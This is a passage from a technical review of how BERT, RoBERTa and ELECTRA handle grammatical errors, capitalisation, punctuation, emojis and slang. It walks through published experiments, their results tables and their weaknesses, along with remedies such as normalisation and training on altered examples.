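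Errors are also spread unevenly, which an average rate doesn't show. A collection in which 7% of words are misspelled will contain many posts with no errors and some that are barely readable, and a classifier may do well on average but repeatedly mislabel posts by the same few writers. To allow for this in their simulations, Náplava and colleagues measured how much the error rate varies between sentences in each corpus and drew a separate rate for each sentence they altered.

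## Do grammatical errors, lost capitals and lost punctuation matter as much?

A misspelling usually causes BERT's tokenizer to split a word into pieces that also occur in other words, but most grammatical errors leave each word intact. In "she go home", every word keeps its own well-trained vector and only the combination is wrong. This suggests that grammatical errors should matter less than misspellings.

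Yin, Long and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors*, tested this with errors modelled on NUCLE, a collection of essays by students at the National University of Singapore who were not native English speakers. Annotators marked and corrected the grammatical errors in the essays, which affect about 6% of the tokens in a typical sentence.

The researchers chose eight common kinds of error: articles, prepositions, linking words such as "however", singular and plural nouns, subject-verb agreement, verb forms, word choice and the position of adverbs. For most of these they built a confusion set, a list of forms that could replace one another. The set for articles contains "a", "an", "the" and no article. The sets for nouns and verbs contain other forms of the same word, and those for word choice contain ten synonyms from WordNet, an electronic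 dictionary. For articles, prepositions and linking words, the researchers also counted how often students used one form in place of another, so that common confusions would also be common in the test.

### Random errors and the worst errors

Their first method samples errors roughly as a learner might make them:

1. A program analyses the sentence's grammar to find where each kind of error could occur.
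2. It draws a kind of error, with the common ones in the essays more likely.
3. It picks a suitable position at random.
4. It draws a replacement from the confusion set.

The second method, a greedy search, looks for the errors that do the most damage:

1. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls.
2. Starting with the word that mattered most, it tries every possible replacement and keeps the most harmful one.
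3. It moves on to the next word until the answer changes or it has altered 15% of the words.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English tests.

| Task | BERT, sampled | BERT, greedy | RoBERTa, sampled | RoBERTa, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3.69 | 31.25 | 3.04 | 20.45 |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 6.59 | 28.76 | 5.66 | 20.65 |
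| MNLI, on kinds of text not used in training | 6.95 | 32.04 | 5.88 | 21.47 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 2.33 | 25.43 | 1.92 | 19.82 |
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 4.73 | 33.54 | 3.53 | 31.06 |

The greedy search did far more damage than sampling, even though it altered only 7% to 10% of words and sampling altered 12% to 15%. Even the sampled errors were about twice as dense as those in the students' essays, so ordinary learner writing should cause BERT to make fewer mistakes than the table shows.

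These percentages also exclude answers that were already wrong on clean text, and a random error might correct some of those. On SST-2, where BERT's accuracy on clean text was 92.1%, the sampled errors therefore lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 points. The errors chosen by the greedy search lowered it to about 61%.

The sampled figures describe the average case, so they are the better guide for a company that sorts customer comments and needs to know how often ordinary errors will mislead its classifier. The greedy figures describe the worst case by showing how often a damaging set of errors exists for a given sentence. That matters if people keep rewording a post until it gets past a moderation filter, although the greedy search also relies on confidence scores that most users never see.

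Repeated attempts could explain much of the gap. If each random version of an SST-2 sentence had a 4.73% chance of changing BERT's answer, and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of nine versions changed it would be 1 − (1 − 0.0473)^9, or about 35%. That is slightly more than the greedy search achieved. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts aren't independent. It is much easier to change the answer for some sentences than for others.

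The worst case also depends on how thoroughly the program searches. A slower method, which combines and mutates sets of errors over many rounds, flipped 59% of BERT's correct answers on both MRPC and SST-2.

RoBERTa did better throughout, but its advantage varied. On sentences that all the tested models had classified correctly, the greedy search flipped 14.4% of RoBERTa's answers and 22.1% of BERT's on MRPC, compared with 28.2% and 30.0% on SST-2. Yin and colleagues suspected that pre-training on more text helped RoBERTa, but they didn't test this.

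Word choice, which is not grammar in the usual sense, accounted for 43% to 50% of the changes in successful greedy searches against BERT on MRPC, MNLI and SST-2. Agreement errors came second, with 18% to 29%. Word choice changes were more common partly because the program could try ten synonyms for a word but only three alternatives for an article. Some of the results are merely odd English, such as "lots of merriment" for "lots of fun" in a film review.

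### What BERT detects

BERT's vectors contain a good deal of information about grammatical errors, even when those errors cause it to give wrong answers. To measure this, Yin and colleagues took 10,000 sentences for each kind of error and put one or two errors into half of them. They kept BERT's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on each layer's output to tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

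The classifier also assigned a weight to each token. The researchers never gave the classifier the positions of the errors, but they counted an error as located if its token had one of the two highest weights. The table gives the score of BERT's best layer in each case.

| Kind of error | Detected | Located |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Preposition | 92.5% | 71.7% |
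| Verb form | 91.4% | 96.3% |
| Singular or plural noun | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| Article | 88.3% | 55.2% |
| Word choice | 86.9% | 84.9% |
| Linking word | 85.5% | 83.9% |
| Word order | 73.8% | 67.8% |

BERT's starting vectors, before any attention layer, averaged only 64.7% for detecting errors and 48.6% for locating them, so most of the information about errors comes from comparing words with their context. Layers seven to nine were generally the best at detecting errors, but the score for locating agreement errors rose from 59.6% in layer nine to 92.4% in layer ten. RoBERTa's best layers averaged 90.4% for detection, slightly above BERT's 87.8%.

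The small classifier was trained to find the errors, so these scores don't mean that BERT corrects them. A sentiment classifier learns only to predict sentiment and may not use the same information.

Researchers used a fill-in-the-blank test to measure how an error affects BERT's predictions of nearby words. They took pairs of student sentences that differed in one word, one correct and one not, hid the same nearby word in both, and compared the probabilities BERT gave it. When "this group of people" became "these group of people", the probability of "group" fell by 0.41. The probability of the word before the error fell by 0.09, and the probability of the word after "group" fell by 0.02.

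Across the whole collection, the largest drops were also at words close to the error and grammatically related to it. A wrong article mostly affected the next word, which is usually part of the phrase the article introduces. A wrong verb ending mostly affected the word before the verb, which is often its subject.

### Grammar compared with spelling

A fair comparison needs the same number of errors of each kind. Moradi and Samwald (2021) came close in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* by allowing one change per text. They fine-tuned the large cased version of BERT on clean text and tested it on altered text. The scores below are F1, accuracy or correlation, depending on the task, multiplied by 100.

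| Task | Clean | One letter replaced | Wrong verb agreement | Changed tense | Words reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 90.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 74.5 |
| Sentiment | 92.2 | 75.5 | 88.2 | 90.1 | 76.4 |
| Finding names | 92.6 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 70.7 |
| Sentence similarity | 82.5 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Question answering | 91.6 | 81.1 | 88.0 | 90.3 | 76.7 |

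One wrong letter lowered BERT's score by 10 to 17 points, while one agreement error lowered it by 2 to 7. The pattern was the same for RoBERTa. This fits the idea that grammatical errors do less harm because they leave the words intact.

The size of the gap is doubtful, however. On film reviews, Sun and colleagues found that one typo in a randomly chosen word lowered BERT's score by about seven points, even though their program tried several typos and kept the worst. A loss of 17 points from a single random letter seems too high by comparison. Each sentence also received at most one change, so those without a suitable verb may have received none. And a typo can hit any word, including "beautiful", while an agreement error usually changes a word such as "is", which has little bearing on whether a review is positive.

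Random grammatical errors probably harm BERT less than random misspellings do, but the difference nearly disappears when a program searches for the most damaging errors. Yin and colleagues used a greedy search that could introduce grammatical errors into about three words of an average SST-2 sentence, and BERT's accuracy fell to about 61%. Sun and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.5% after making three typos in important words.

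### When the answer should change

A good classifier should ignore the error in "they was late" but respond to a missing "not". Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare altered texts with the originals. The participants judged that 94% of the texts with misspellings, changed capitals, repeated words, agreement errors or changed tenses were understandable and kept their meaning.

Only 39% of the texts altered by deleting words, substituting synonyms, adding or removing negations, or reordering words were judged to still make sense and fit their original label. Another 12% made sense but needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense.

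The researchers therefore checked the examples with deletions, synonyms and negations by hand and corrected labels where necessary. They didn't check the reordered sentences, so some of the losses in the last column of the table may be reasonable responses to a changed or garbled meaning. On examples with a changed negation, where a model can fail by giving the same answer as before, BERT scored 84.6 for sentiment and 68.5 for similarity, compared with 92.2 and 82.5 on the original test sets.

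Whether a change of tense matters depends on the task. It can change the sentiment of a sentence, since "I loved this phone" may express regret where "I love this phone" expresses praise. In MNLI, it can change whether one sentence follows from another. It rarely affects what type of question someone is asking.

The greedy search also changed the meaning of some sentences. Two of the researchers judged 200 of the altered sentences from MNLI and SST-2, and their answers changed in about 12% of cases. In one QNLI example, the question is which flower people seek on Midsummer's Eve. The search changed "looking for the fern flower" to "seem at the fern flower", so a model could reasonably decide that the new sentence doesn't answer the question.

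### Capitals and names

Losing capitals does little harm to most sentence classifiers, but writing everything in capitals does more. *UniCase* (Powalski and Stanisławek, 2020) trained a model with RoBERTa's design from scratch, then fine-tuned and tested it on eight GLUE tasks. Its average score was 82.87 with ordinary capitals, 82.31 in lowercase and 77.19 in all capitals.

Fragmentation explains at least part of this. RoBERTa's tokeniser keeps "acknowledgement" whole but splits "Acknowledgement" into three tokens and "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" into six. The fine-tuning data in this experiment included all-capitals text, so a classifier fine-tuned without it would probably lose more performance.

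Finding names is different, because capitals are one of the best clues. In a supplement to their study, Náplava and colleagues lowercased the test text for a name-finding system. F1 fell from 91.68 to 49.01 in English and from 83.07 to 50.69 in Czech, but only from 82.65 to 73.61 in German. They explain that most capitalised words in English and Czech are names. German capitalises all nouns, so a system trained on it can't rely on capitals as much.

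This is only part of the explanation. Although a capital letter in German doesn't prove that a word is a name, a lowercase letter is strong evidence that it isn't. *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan, 2019) tested a BiLSTM, an older type of network, and its F1 on German fell from 79.5 to 6.5 when the text was lowercased. Something else in the newer system must have helped it recognise German names.

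These figures also don't show what happens to a fine-tuned BERT. The system comes from *Neural Architectures for Nested NER through Linearization* (Straková, Straka and Hajič, 2019), which describes several versions. The versions with BERT use the uncased model without fine-tuning it, and add separate vectors for whole words and characters. Uncased BERT treats "London" and "london" as the same word, so any loss from lowercasing must come from the other vectors.

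Náplava and colleagues don't say which version they used. Their scores on ordinary text are closest to those of a version without BERT, which scored 91.87 in English and 82.68 in German. Retraining can shift scores by as much, so this only hints that they used that version.

They ran into a similar problem with Czech accents. They had expected uncased BERT, which ignores accents, to protect their tagging system when they removed the accents from the text. Accuracy still fell sharply, which they attributed to the system's own word and character vectors.

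Moradi and Samwald tested cased BERT more directly. When they changed the capitalization of one word per text, the model's F1 for finding names fell from 92.6 to 81.2, about as much as after one wrong letter. As with their spelling results, the true loss may be smaller.

### Cased or uncased?

In its release notes for BERT, reproduced in wdk-docs' *预先训练的模型*, Google recommends the uncased model unless capitals matter for the task, as they do for finding names or labelling parts of speech. This is still sensible advice for classifying posts. Uncased BERT produces the same output whether a post is in lowercase, ordinary capitals or all capitals, but it loses the distinction between "US" and "us" and the emphasis in "FINE".

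The uncased model can work well even for names. In *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, Mayhew, Gupta and Roth (2019) trained a BiLSTM on news with ordinary capitals, and its F1 fell from 90.2 to 24.3 on lowercased text. A system that used vectors from uncased BERT, and was trained and tested on lowercased text, reached 91.0. Evidently, a system can recognise most names without capitals if it hasn't learned to depend on them.

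Real tweets are harder, because some people use capitals normally and others don't. In one example from Bodapati and colleagues, a system trained on news with ordinary capitals missed the place name in "OHIO IS STUPID I HATE IT", while one trained on news without capitals found it. In another, a tweet about going to Raging Waters, a water park, only the first system found the name, because the capitals were the main sign that it was one.

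It therefore helps to train on both capitalized and lowercased text. In *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019) trained a system on news using ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT, and tested how well it found names in tweets. With ordinary capitals in training, F1 was 58.6. Lowercasing both the training text and the tweets reduced it to 53.1, but training on the original text plus a lowercased copy raised it to 66.1. Training on both also worked better in other tests on news, including some with uncased BERT.

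A cased model is therefore better for finding names when capitals are reliable, and an uncased one is better when they are mostly missing. When some posts have reliable capitals and others don't, a cased model trained on both capitalized and lowercased text is probably safest.

### Punctuation

Missing or wrong punctuation can also reduce accuracy, especially when a task depends on sentence structure. Náplava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to find answers in a paragraph and then added errors modelled on several groups of Czech writers. Punctuation errors lowered F1 for every group. This may be because the model has to mark where an answer starts and ends, and those points often fall at commas or full stops.

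It was clear even before BERT that missing punctuation hurt parsers, which work out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. *Nightmare at test time* (2018) found that removing all punctuation from news text lowered one neural parser's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that it made five mistakes for every three it had made before. A version trained without punctuation did better than the other parsers on informal text from Yahoo Answers and user reviews.

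## What happens to emojis and slang inside the model?

People often use emojis as punctuation. *Playing with Words at the National Library of Sweden* (2020), which describes a Swedish version of BERT, gives the example "Hej 😀 Vad heter du?" ("Hi 😀 What's your name?"), where the grinning face ends the first sentence. The original BERT's vocabulary has an entry for the full stop but not for the grinning face.

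### One emoji, two tokenisers

The grinning face emoji isn't in WordPiece's vocabulary. WordPiece can't split a single character into smaller pieces, so it replaces the emoji with [UNK]. A crying face or a slice of pizza also becomes [UNK], so BERT's input shows that the post contained an unknown symbol, but not which one.

RoBERTa's tokeniser starts from an emoji's bytes, which are 240, 159, 152 and 128 for the grinning face and 240, 159, 152 and 173 for the loudly crying face. Only the last byte differs, so if the tokeniser merges the first three, both emojis begin with the same token and differ in the second. The attention layers then have to combine the two tokens into one meaning, and how well this works depends on how many emojis the pre-training data contained.

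Delobelle and Berendt (2019), in *Time to Take Emoji Seriously*, report that BERT's vocabulary contains no emojis. They are missing because of the text used to build it. According to *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019), Google built the multilingual version's vocabulary from Wikipedia, where emojis are rare. Its 119,547 entries cover 9,997 different characters. "No emojis" may be slightly too strong, because Wikipedia does use a few older symbols, such as playing card suits, that phones now display as emojis.

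The list also lacks emoticons such as ":)", but this matters less because BERT's cleaning program splits text at punctuation marks, turning ":)" into a colon and a bracket. Both are on the list, and fine-tuning can teach the model what the pair means.

An emoji can also destroy the word next to it. Apache OpenNLP's *Class BertTokenizer* lists the cleaning steps that come before WordPiece, and they separate punctuation marks but not emojis. If someone types "sky🙂" without a space, this happens:

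1. The cleaning program finds no space or punctuation mark, so it leaves "sky🙂" in one piece.
2. WordPiece finds "sky" in its list and cuts it off.
3. It looks for the smiling face as a continuation piece and finds nothing.
4. It replaces the whole unit, including "sky", with [UNK].

A user of a multilingual model related to BERT reported in *Emojis poisoning tokenizer*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, that "sky" became token 62368 but "sky🙂" became token 100, the unknown token [UNK]. Putting a space before every emoji preserves the word.

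By the same rule, a row of five laughing faces without spaces becomes a single [UNK], so BERT gets the same input for five faces as for one. Such rows are probably common. Shoeb and de Melo (2021), in *Assessing Emoji Use in Modern Text Processing Tools*, examined 22.3 million tweets, nearly all with emojis, and found more than one emoji in 74% of them.

### Skin tones and joined emojis

Some emojis consist of several characters that a phone draws as one picture. A waving hand with light skin is the ordinary waving hand followed by a character for the skin tone. A family is a man, a woman, a girl and a boy, joined by an invisible character called the zero-width joiner. Shoeb and de Melo found skin tones in 5.85% of the tweets they examined and joined emojis in 0.43%.

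RoBERTa receives these emojis as bytes. The hand with its skin tone takes eight bytes and the family takes 25, so one emoji can use as many tokens as a short sentence. BERT's cleaning program treats the joiner as a control character and removes it. This leaves four emojis of people with no spaces between them, and WordPiece turns them into one [UNK].

The extra characters become a problem once someone adds emojis to BERT's vocabulary, because the model may then receive a family emoji as four separate emojis of people. The Swedish library added skin-tone characters to its vocabulary by hand, along with emojis that its tokeniser-building program had filtered out.

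Other programs may damage an emoji before it reaches the encoder. Shoeb and de Melo ran widely used text-processing tools on 100 real tweets. Gensim deleted every emoji. NLTK's tweet tokeniser split family emojis into individual people and joiner characters, and spaCy separated hand emojis from their skin tones. None of the tools handled every case, but the test can't rank the tools reliably because it had only ten tweets for most types of emoji.

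### When emojis and slang replace words

The most detailed measurements come from *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026). In natural language inference (NLI), the task behind MNLI (MultiNLI), a model classifies whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Aluguvelly fine-tuned two encoders, ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large, on clean text. ELECTRA-small has 14 million parameters and uses WordPiece, like BERT. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters.

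Both models learned and took the test on two collections. SNLI pairs captions of photographs with sentences that crowdworkers wrote, and MultiNLI covers ten kinds of text, including fiction, phone conversations and government documents. Aluguvelly then altered the test pairs in four ways:

- Slang replaced standard words and phrases, as in "gonna" for "going to", "pic" for "picture" and "homie" for "friend".
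- Emojis replaced nouns and verbs such as "man" and "running", on average 3.2 words per SNLI pair.
- A filler expression, such as "deadass", "no cap", "tbh" or "bet", followed the hypothesis. These mean roughly "seriously", "no lie", "to be honest" and "agreed".
- The last version combined all three.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Clean | Slang | Emojis | Filler words | All three |
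|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.07 | 87.97 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.51 | 80.83 | 80.97 | 75.54 | 76.11 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.12 | 92.80 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.55 | 90.06 | 89.80 | 87.57 | 87.99 |

Slang lowered the score by at most 1.1 points. WordPiece could build every slang word from its vocabulary, and words like "gonna" and "pic" are common enough on the web and in novels' dialogue to have appeared in an encoder's training data. The test doesn't cover respellings such as "l8" or "tmrw", which split into unhelpful pieces as misspellings do. It also leaves out slang that gives an old word a new meaning, except among the filler words.

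Those expressions did far more harm, although they add nothing to the content of a sentence. Aluguvelly attributes this to distribution shift, because none of them occurs in the SNLI or MultiNLI training data. The models also have well-trained vectors for some of the words in other senses, such as "cap" for a hat and "bet" for a wager. The hypothesis "boys play football deadass" therefore seems to contain something that the premise doesn't mention, and ELECTRA labelled it a contradiction.

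Filler words lowered RoBERTa's score on SNLI by 3.4 points and ELECTRA's by 8.9. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more informal writing, which may have helped, but it is also 25 times larger, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Emojis lowered both models' accuracy by about eight points on SNLI, but by less than one point on MultiNLI. Aluguvelly suggests that MultiNLI's greater variety of subjects explains the difference. A simpler explanation is that the program probably replaced fewer words with emojis in MultiNLI. Its list contains nouns and verbs common in photo captions, such as "man", "park" and "running", which are rarer in government documents. GPT-4o-mini, a much larger generative model that was not trained on either collection, similarly lost 4.9 points on SNLI and 0.2 on MultiNLI.

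### What ELECTRA gets wrong

Aluguvelly counted tokens to find out why emojis reduce the models' performance. With ELECTRA's tokeniser, 93.6% of the SNLI pairs with emojis contained at least one [UNK] token, with an average of 2.91 per pair. Slang and filler words produced no [UNK] tokens. With RoBERTa's tokeniser, the number of tokens per word rose 16.7%, from 1.153 to 1.346. If a pair has about 22 words, that is between two and three tokens for each emoji.

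The table shows how ELECTRA labelled the altered SNLI pairs, in per cent. In each row, the emoji figures add up to 100, and so do the filler-word figures.

| Correct label | Emojis: entailment | Emojis: neutral | Emojis: contradiction | Fillers: entailment | Fillers: neutral | Fillers: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 85 | 11 | 4 | 71 | 15 | 14 |
| Neutral | 11 | 80 | 9 | 6 | 77 | 17 |
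| Contradiction | 10 | 12 | 78 | 2 | 5 | 93 |

According to Aluguvelly, emojis push ELECTRA's answers towards "neutral" and filler words push them towards "contradiction". The second claim is right. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so each should make up about a third of the answers, but "contradiction" made up 41% with filler words.

The first claim doesn't match the table. With emojis, "neutral" made up 34% of the answers, almost exactly its proper share, while "contradiction" fell to 30% and "entailment" rose to 35%. This makes sense if the emojis mainly hide differences between the sentences. "A man is running" may contradict "a woman is sleeping", but when the nouns and verbs all become [UNK], the two sentences look the same.

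### Which repairs work, and why

Aluguvelly tried three remedies. The first, noise augmentation, added altered copies of about half the training examples. The second cleaned each test pair before it reached the model by expanding slang, turning emojis back into words and removing fillers. The third combined both. The results on SNLI are below, again as accuracy in per cent.

| Model and remedy | Clean | Emojis | Filler words | All three |
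|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, none | 89.07 | 80.93 | 80.19 | 75.88 |
| ELECTRA, altered training copies | 89.41 | 84.67 | 89.44 | 84.50 |
| ELECTRA, cleaning | 89.05 | 88.71 | 82.36 | 84.43 |
| ELECTRA, both | 89.24 | 88.96 | 89.26 | 88.93 |
| RoBERTa, none | 93.12 | 85.12 | 89.77 | 82.14 |
| RoBERTa, altered training copies | 92.94 | 92.74 | 92.91 | 92.78 |
| RoBERTa, cleaning | 92.97 | 92.70 | 90.63 | 91.02 |
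| RoBERTa, both | 93.00 | 92.87 | 92.89 | 92.88 |

With both remedies, each model came within a third of a percentage point of its original accuracy on clean text, even with all three alterations. On MultiNLI, the combination raised ELECTRA from 76.1% to 82.1% and RoBERTa from 88.0% to 90.2%. The first attempt to train RoBERTa on altered copies collapsed to 33.8% accuracy, the level of guessing. Training succeeded only after Aluguvelly made the program start with smaller adjustments.

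Aluguvelly concludes that, in both models and both collections, cleaning works better for emojis and training on altered copies works better for filler words. The emoji finding holds for ELECTRA on SNLI, which scores 88.7% after cleaning and 84.7% after extra training. Cleaning supposedly works better for emojis because the tokeniser has already discarded the information that training would need.

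For RoBERTa on SNLI, however, cleaning and extra training worked almost equally well, reaching 92.70% and 92.74%, a difference of about four pairs out of 9,842. ELECTRA's results on MultiNLI are just as close, at 81.50% and 81.48%. RoBERTa scored slightly higher on MultiNLI with cleaning (90.31%) than with extra training (90.09%), but the difference is within the margin of error.

The tie is more consistent with how the tokenisers work than Aluguvelly's conclusion is. RoBERTa's bytes still identify the emoji, so the model can learn from examples that a certain sequence means "man". Aluguvelly describes the byte pieces as carrying no meaning, but RoBERTa regained nearly eight points by training on them, so it must have learned some meaning from them. ELECTRA can't learn this from [UNK]. It still gained 3.7 points from the altered copies, perhaps because it learned that [UNK]s in the same place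 in the premise and hypothesis often stand for the same thing.

The comparison for filler words has a more serious problem. Aluguvelly reports that the cleaning program removed every filler. The cleaned pairs should then be almost identical to the originals, and ELECTRA should score about 89% on them, but it scored 82.4%. Either the program missed many fillers during the test or it changed something else, such as the final full stop. The low score therefore isn't good evidence that removing filler words works badly.

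The cleaning results for emojis also overstate how well the program would handle real posts, because it had a list of the substitutions it was meant to reverse. Even with this list, it recovered the exact word only 73% of the time, because the same emoji could stand for "man", "boy" or "guy". Real posts contain emojis that no list of nouns includes, and people combine emojis to express things that no single word captures.

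Aluguvelly altered every test pair and acknowledges that the losses are probably an upper bound. If 20.7% of tweets contain an emoji, as Emojipedia counted, and accuracy on those tweets falls by 8.1 points, as ELECTRA's did, average accuracy falls by 1.7 points. Even this estimate assumes that the emojis in a tweet replace about three important words, which they rarely do. Any remedy would also raise average accuracy by less than it would in the test.

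### Emojis that add feeling

When an emoji replaces a noun, the grammar shows that something is missing, and the surrounding words may reveal what it was. But most emojis follow a complete sentence and add a feeling or change its tone, and the words often give no clue to the feeling or tone intended. In one of Shoeb and de Melo's examples, "They are going to start a direct flight soon" is good news when followed by a face with heart-shaped eyes and bad news when followed by a crying face.

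If two versions of a post differ only in the face emoji at the end, BERT receives the same tokens for both, with [UNK] in place of the emoji, so it must give both the same answer. Fine-tuning can only teach it whether posts with unknown symbols tend to be positive or negative overall. RoBERTa receives different tokens for the two faces and can learn to tell them apart.

Older sentiment tools have a similar weakness. Shoeb and de Melo added strongly positive or negative emojis to neutral sentences and ran them through three analysers that come with NLTK and TextBlob. All three correctly rated the plain sentences as neutral, but none changed its rating when any of the emojis were added. One of them, VADER, handles emojis by scoring the words in their official descriptions, which evidently weren't positive or negative enough to change the rating.

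The tools also mislabelled many emojis that stand in for words. In a set of 23 tweets, emojis served as nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs or punctuation, such as an upward arrow after "My credit score went". The best tools labelled 61% of the emojis correctly, and none recognised an emoji used as an adverb or a punctuation mark.

It is hard for a program to tell the two uses apart. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026), a study of emojis and sarcasm on Twitter, counts an emoji as a substitute for a word if it comes at the end of a sentence or just before the final punctuation mark, and otherwise as an addition. By this rule, the thumbs-down in "They decided to release it 👎" is a substitute, although the sentence is complete without it. The dog in "I took my 🐕 to the park" would count as an addition, although it replaces a word.

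### Four treatments on real posts

Researchers commonly deal with emojis in four ways: deleting them, translating them into words, giving them their own tokens, or pre-training the encoder on text that contains them. No study here compares all four on the same posts, and each study's design makes its result hard to interpret.

Deleting emojis is the simplest approach. With BERT, this loses little compared with replacing them with [UNK], and it preserves words that would otherwise become [UNK] because an emoji is attached. With a model that can represent emojis, deletion removes evidence. *IIIDYT at IEST 2018* (2018) describes a pre-BERT system that predicts the emotion behind a tweet, with 76.6% accuracy on tweets with emojis and 68.0% on those without. This gap doesn't prove that the emojis helped, since people may use them in tweets whose emotion is already obvious. Stronger evidence is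 that removing certain emojis from the same tweets lowered accuracy.

*SMTCE* (2022), a comparison of BERT-type models on Vietnamese social media, recommends against deleting emojis when the task is to recognise emotions. With emojis and emoticons translated into Vietnamese words, F1 reached 64.40%, 4.66 points above the dataset creators' score. The dataset creators used a different system as well as a different treatment of emojis, so the comparison doesn't show how much the translation contributed.

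In *An Effective BERT-Based Pipeline for Twitter Sentiment Analysis*, Pota, Ventura and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an Italian BERT on 7,410 tweets and tested it on 2,000, first leaving the tweets unchanged and then replacing emojis with their Italian names. They trained each version three times. The combined F1 for detecting positive and negative sentiment rose from 0.7437 to 0.7500.

Translating an emoji into words changed how BERT classified one tweet about Rome's Piazza di Spagna. The tweet said only "a few minutes ago" and "no comment", followed by an angry face. BERT called it neutral at first, but detected the negative sentiment after the program replaced the emoji with "Faccina Arrabbiata" ("angry face").

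But the same program also split hashtags into words and replaced links and usernames. The test tweets contained 2,180 hashtags and only 145 emojis, so at least about 93% of the tweets had no emoji. Most of the gain probably came from the hashtags. F1 rose from 0.746 to 0.762 for negative sentiment but fell from 0.741 to 0.738 for positive sentiment. The model found more of the positive tweets but also mislabelled more of the others as positive.

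In *Improving Sentiment Analysis of Mobile App Reviews through Emoji and Slang Normalization*, Dey, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026) report a larger gain than the Italian study did. They collected 54,544 reviews of Instagram and WhatsApp and labeled them by star rating, with one or two stars as negative, three as neutral and four or five as positive. They fine-tuned the top four layers of uncased BERT on four versions of the text and tested each on 5,455 reviews.

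Their main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, with each class counting equally however rare it is.

| Treatment | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.05% | 0.5277 |
| Emojis turned into words | 77.84% | 0.5638 |
| Slang turned into standard English | 78.22% | 0.5718 |
| Both | 77.93% | 0.5590 |

Macro F1 was three to four points higher with translated slang, but only 0.29% of the reviews, about 16 in the test set, contain slang from the researchers' dictionary. The version with translated slang classified about 64 more reviews correctly than the untreated one, so at least 48 of those can't be due to changes in the reviews themselves.

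Dey and colleagues suggest that slang tends to appear in short reviews where one word decides the sentiment. That could explain a gain on 16 reviews, but not on 64. Translating slang in the training set changed only about 127 of 43,634 examples, so the gain most likely came from chance variation between training runs. If chance can produce the largest gain in the table, it can also produce the smaller gain from translating emojis.

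Macro F1 exaggerates such variation because the neutral class counts for a third of the score, even though only 6.7% of the reviews are neutral. If one version of the model happens to label a few more neutral reviews correctly and its F1 for that class rises by ten points, macro F1 rises by more than three points, while accuracy barely changes, as in the table.

Dey and colleagues tested whether the version with both treatments was better than the untreated one. It corrected 228 of the untreated version's errors and made 180 new ones. If the two models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the test compares two finished models, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would remain if both were trained again with a different random start.

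Some of the corrections are still plausible. For example, the model without emoji translation rated "Not working again" with a sad-face emoji as neutral, while the model given the words "sad face" rated it negative. Emojis occur in 11.25% of the reviews, so translating them could have a real effect. Training the models several times and scoring the reviews with emojis separately would show how large that effect is.

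Delobelle and Berendt tried the third treatment, giving emojis their own tokens. They added 3,627 entries to multilingual BERT's vocabulary, covering 2,740 emojis and some alternative names. They then continued pre-training so that the model could learn vectors for the new tokens, and fine-tuned it on 2,000 question-and-answer pairs from customer service on Twitter. For each of 600 test messages, the model had to pick the real reply from 100 candidates.

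The model with emoji tokens chose the correct reply in 17.8% of the 600 test pairs, compared with 12.7% for ordinary multilingual BERT, a difference of about 31 replies. But only 8.75% of the messages contain emojis, so perhaps 50 pairs were affected. The emojis could account for the whole gain only if they turned more than half of those pairs from wrong to right.

The extra pre-training is a better explanation. Delobelle and Berendt describe it only for the model with emoji tokens, so that model was probably trained on more of this kind of text than the other model. Most of the 3,627 new tokens can't have contributed, because only 170 of the 2,000 pairs contain emojis and most of the tokens would never have appeared in a training example from this collection. A fair test would give both models the same additional training and change only the vocabulary.

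There are easier ways to add tokens. The multilingual BERT vocabulary has about 100 reserved places, some of them unused. An engineer could assign the unused ones to the most common emojis without enlarging the table. The new vectors also don't have to start from random numbers. *emoji2vec* (2016) derived a vector for each emoji from the words in its official description. Adding these to an older set of word vectors improved sentiment classification of tweets, especially tweets with emojis.

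The fourth treatment, pre-training with emojis, lets the model learn from how people use them. Delobelle and Berendt describe DeepMoji, an earlier network trained to predict which emoji each of 1,246 million tweets had contained. Its sentiment ratings later matched human ratings slightly better than people's ratings matched one another. The Swedish library added emojis to its model's vocabulary before pre-training, so the model could learn their vectors along with those of ordinary words.

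Pre-training can also be combined with translating emojis into words. BERTweet, an encoder pre-trained on English tweets, receives each emoji as its name in words. Users need one of two old versions of the emoji program because the names in newer versions no longer match BERTweet's vocabulary, according to *Update tokenization_bertweet.py*, a note in transformers, the software library that distributes the model.

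A model that learns from real use also picks up information about the writers. When Shoeb and de Melo examined vectors trained on tweets, the emojis closest to clapping hands of a given skin tone were mostly other emojis of the same tone. This could lead a classifier to associate a skin tone with a label such as "abusive". Removing the skin-tone character before training avoids that risk but also discards a choice the writer made.

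### What a name leaves out

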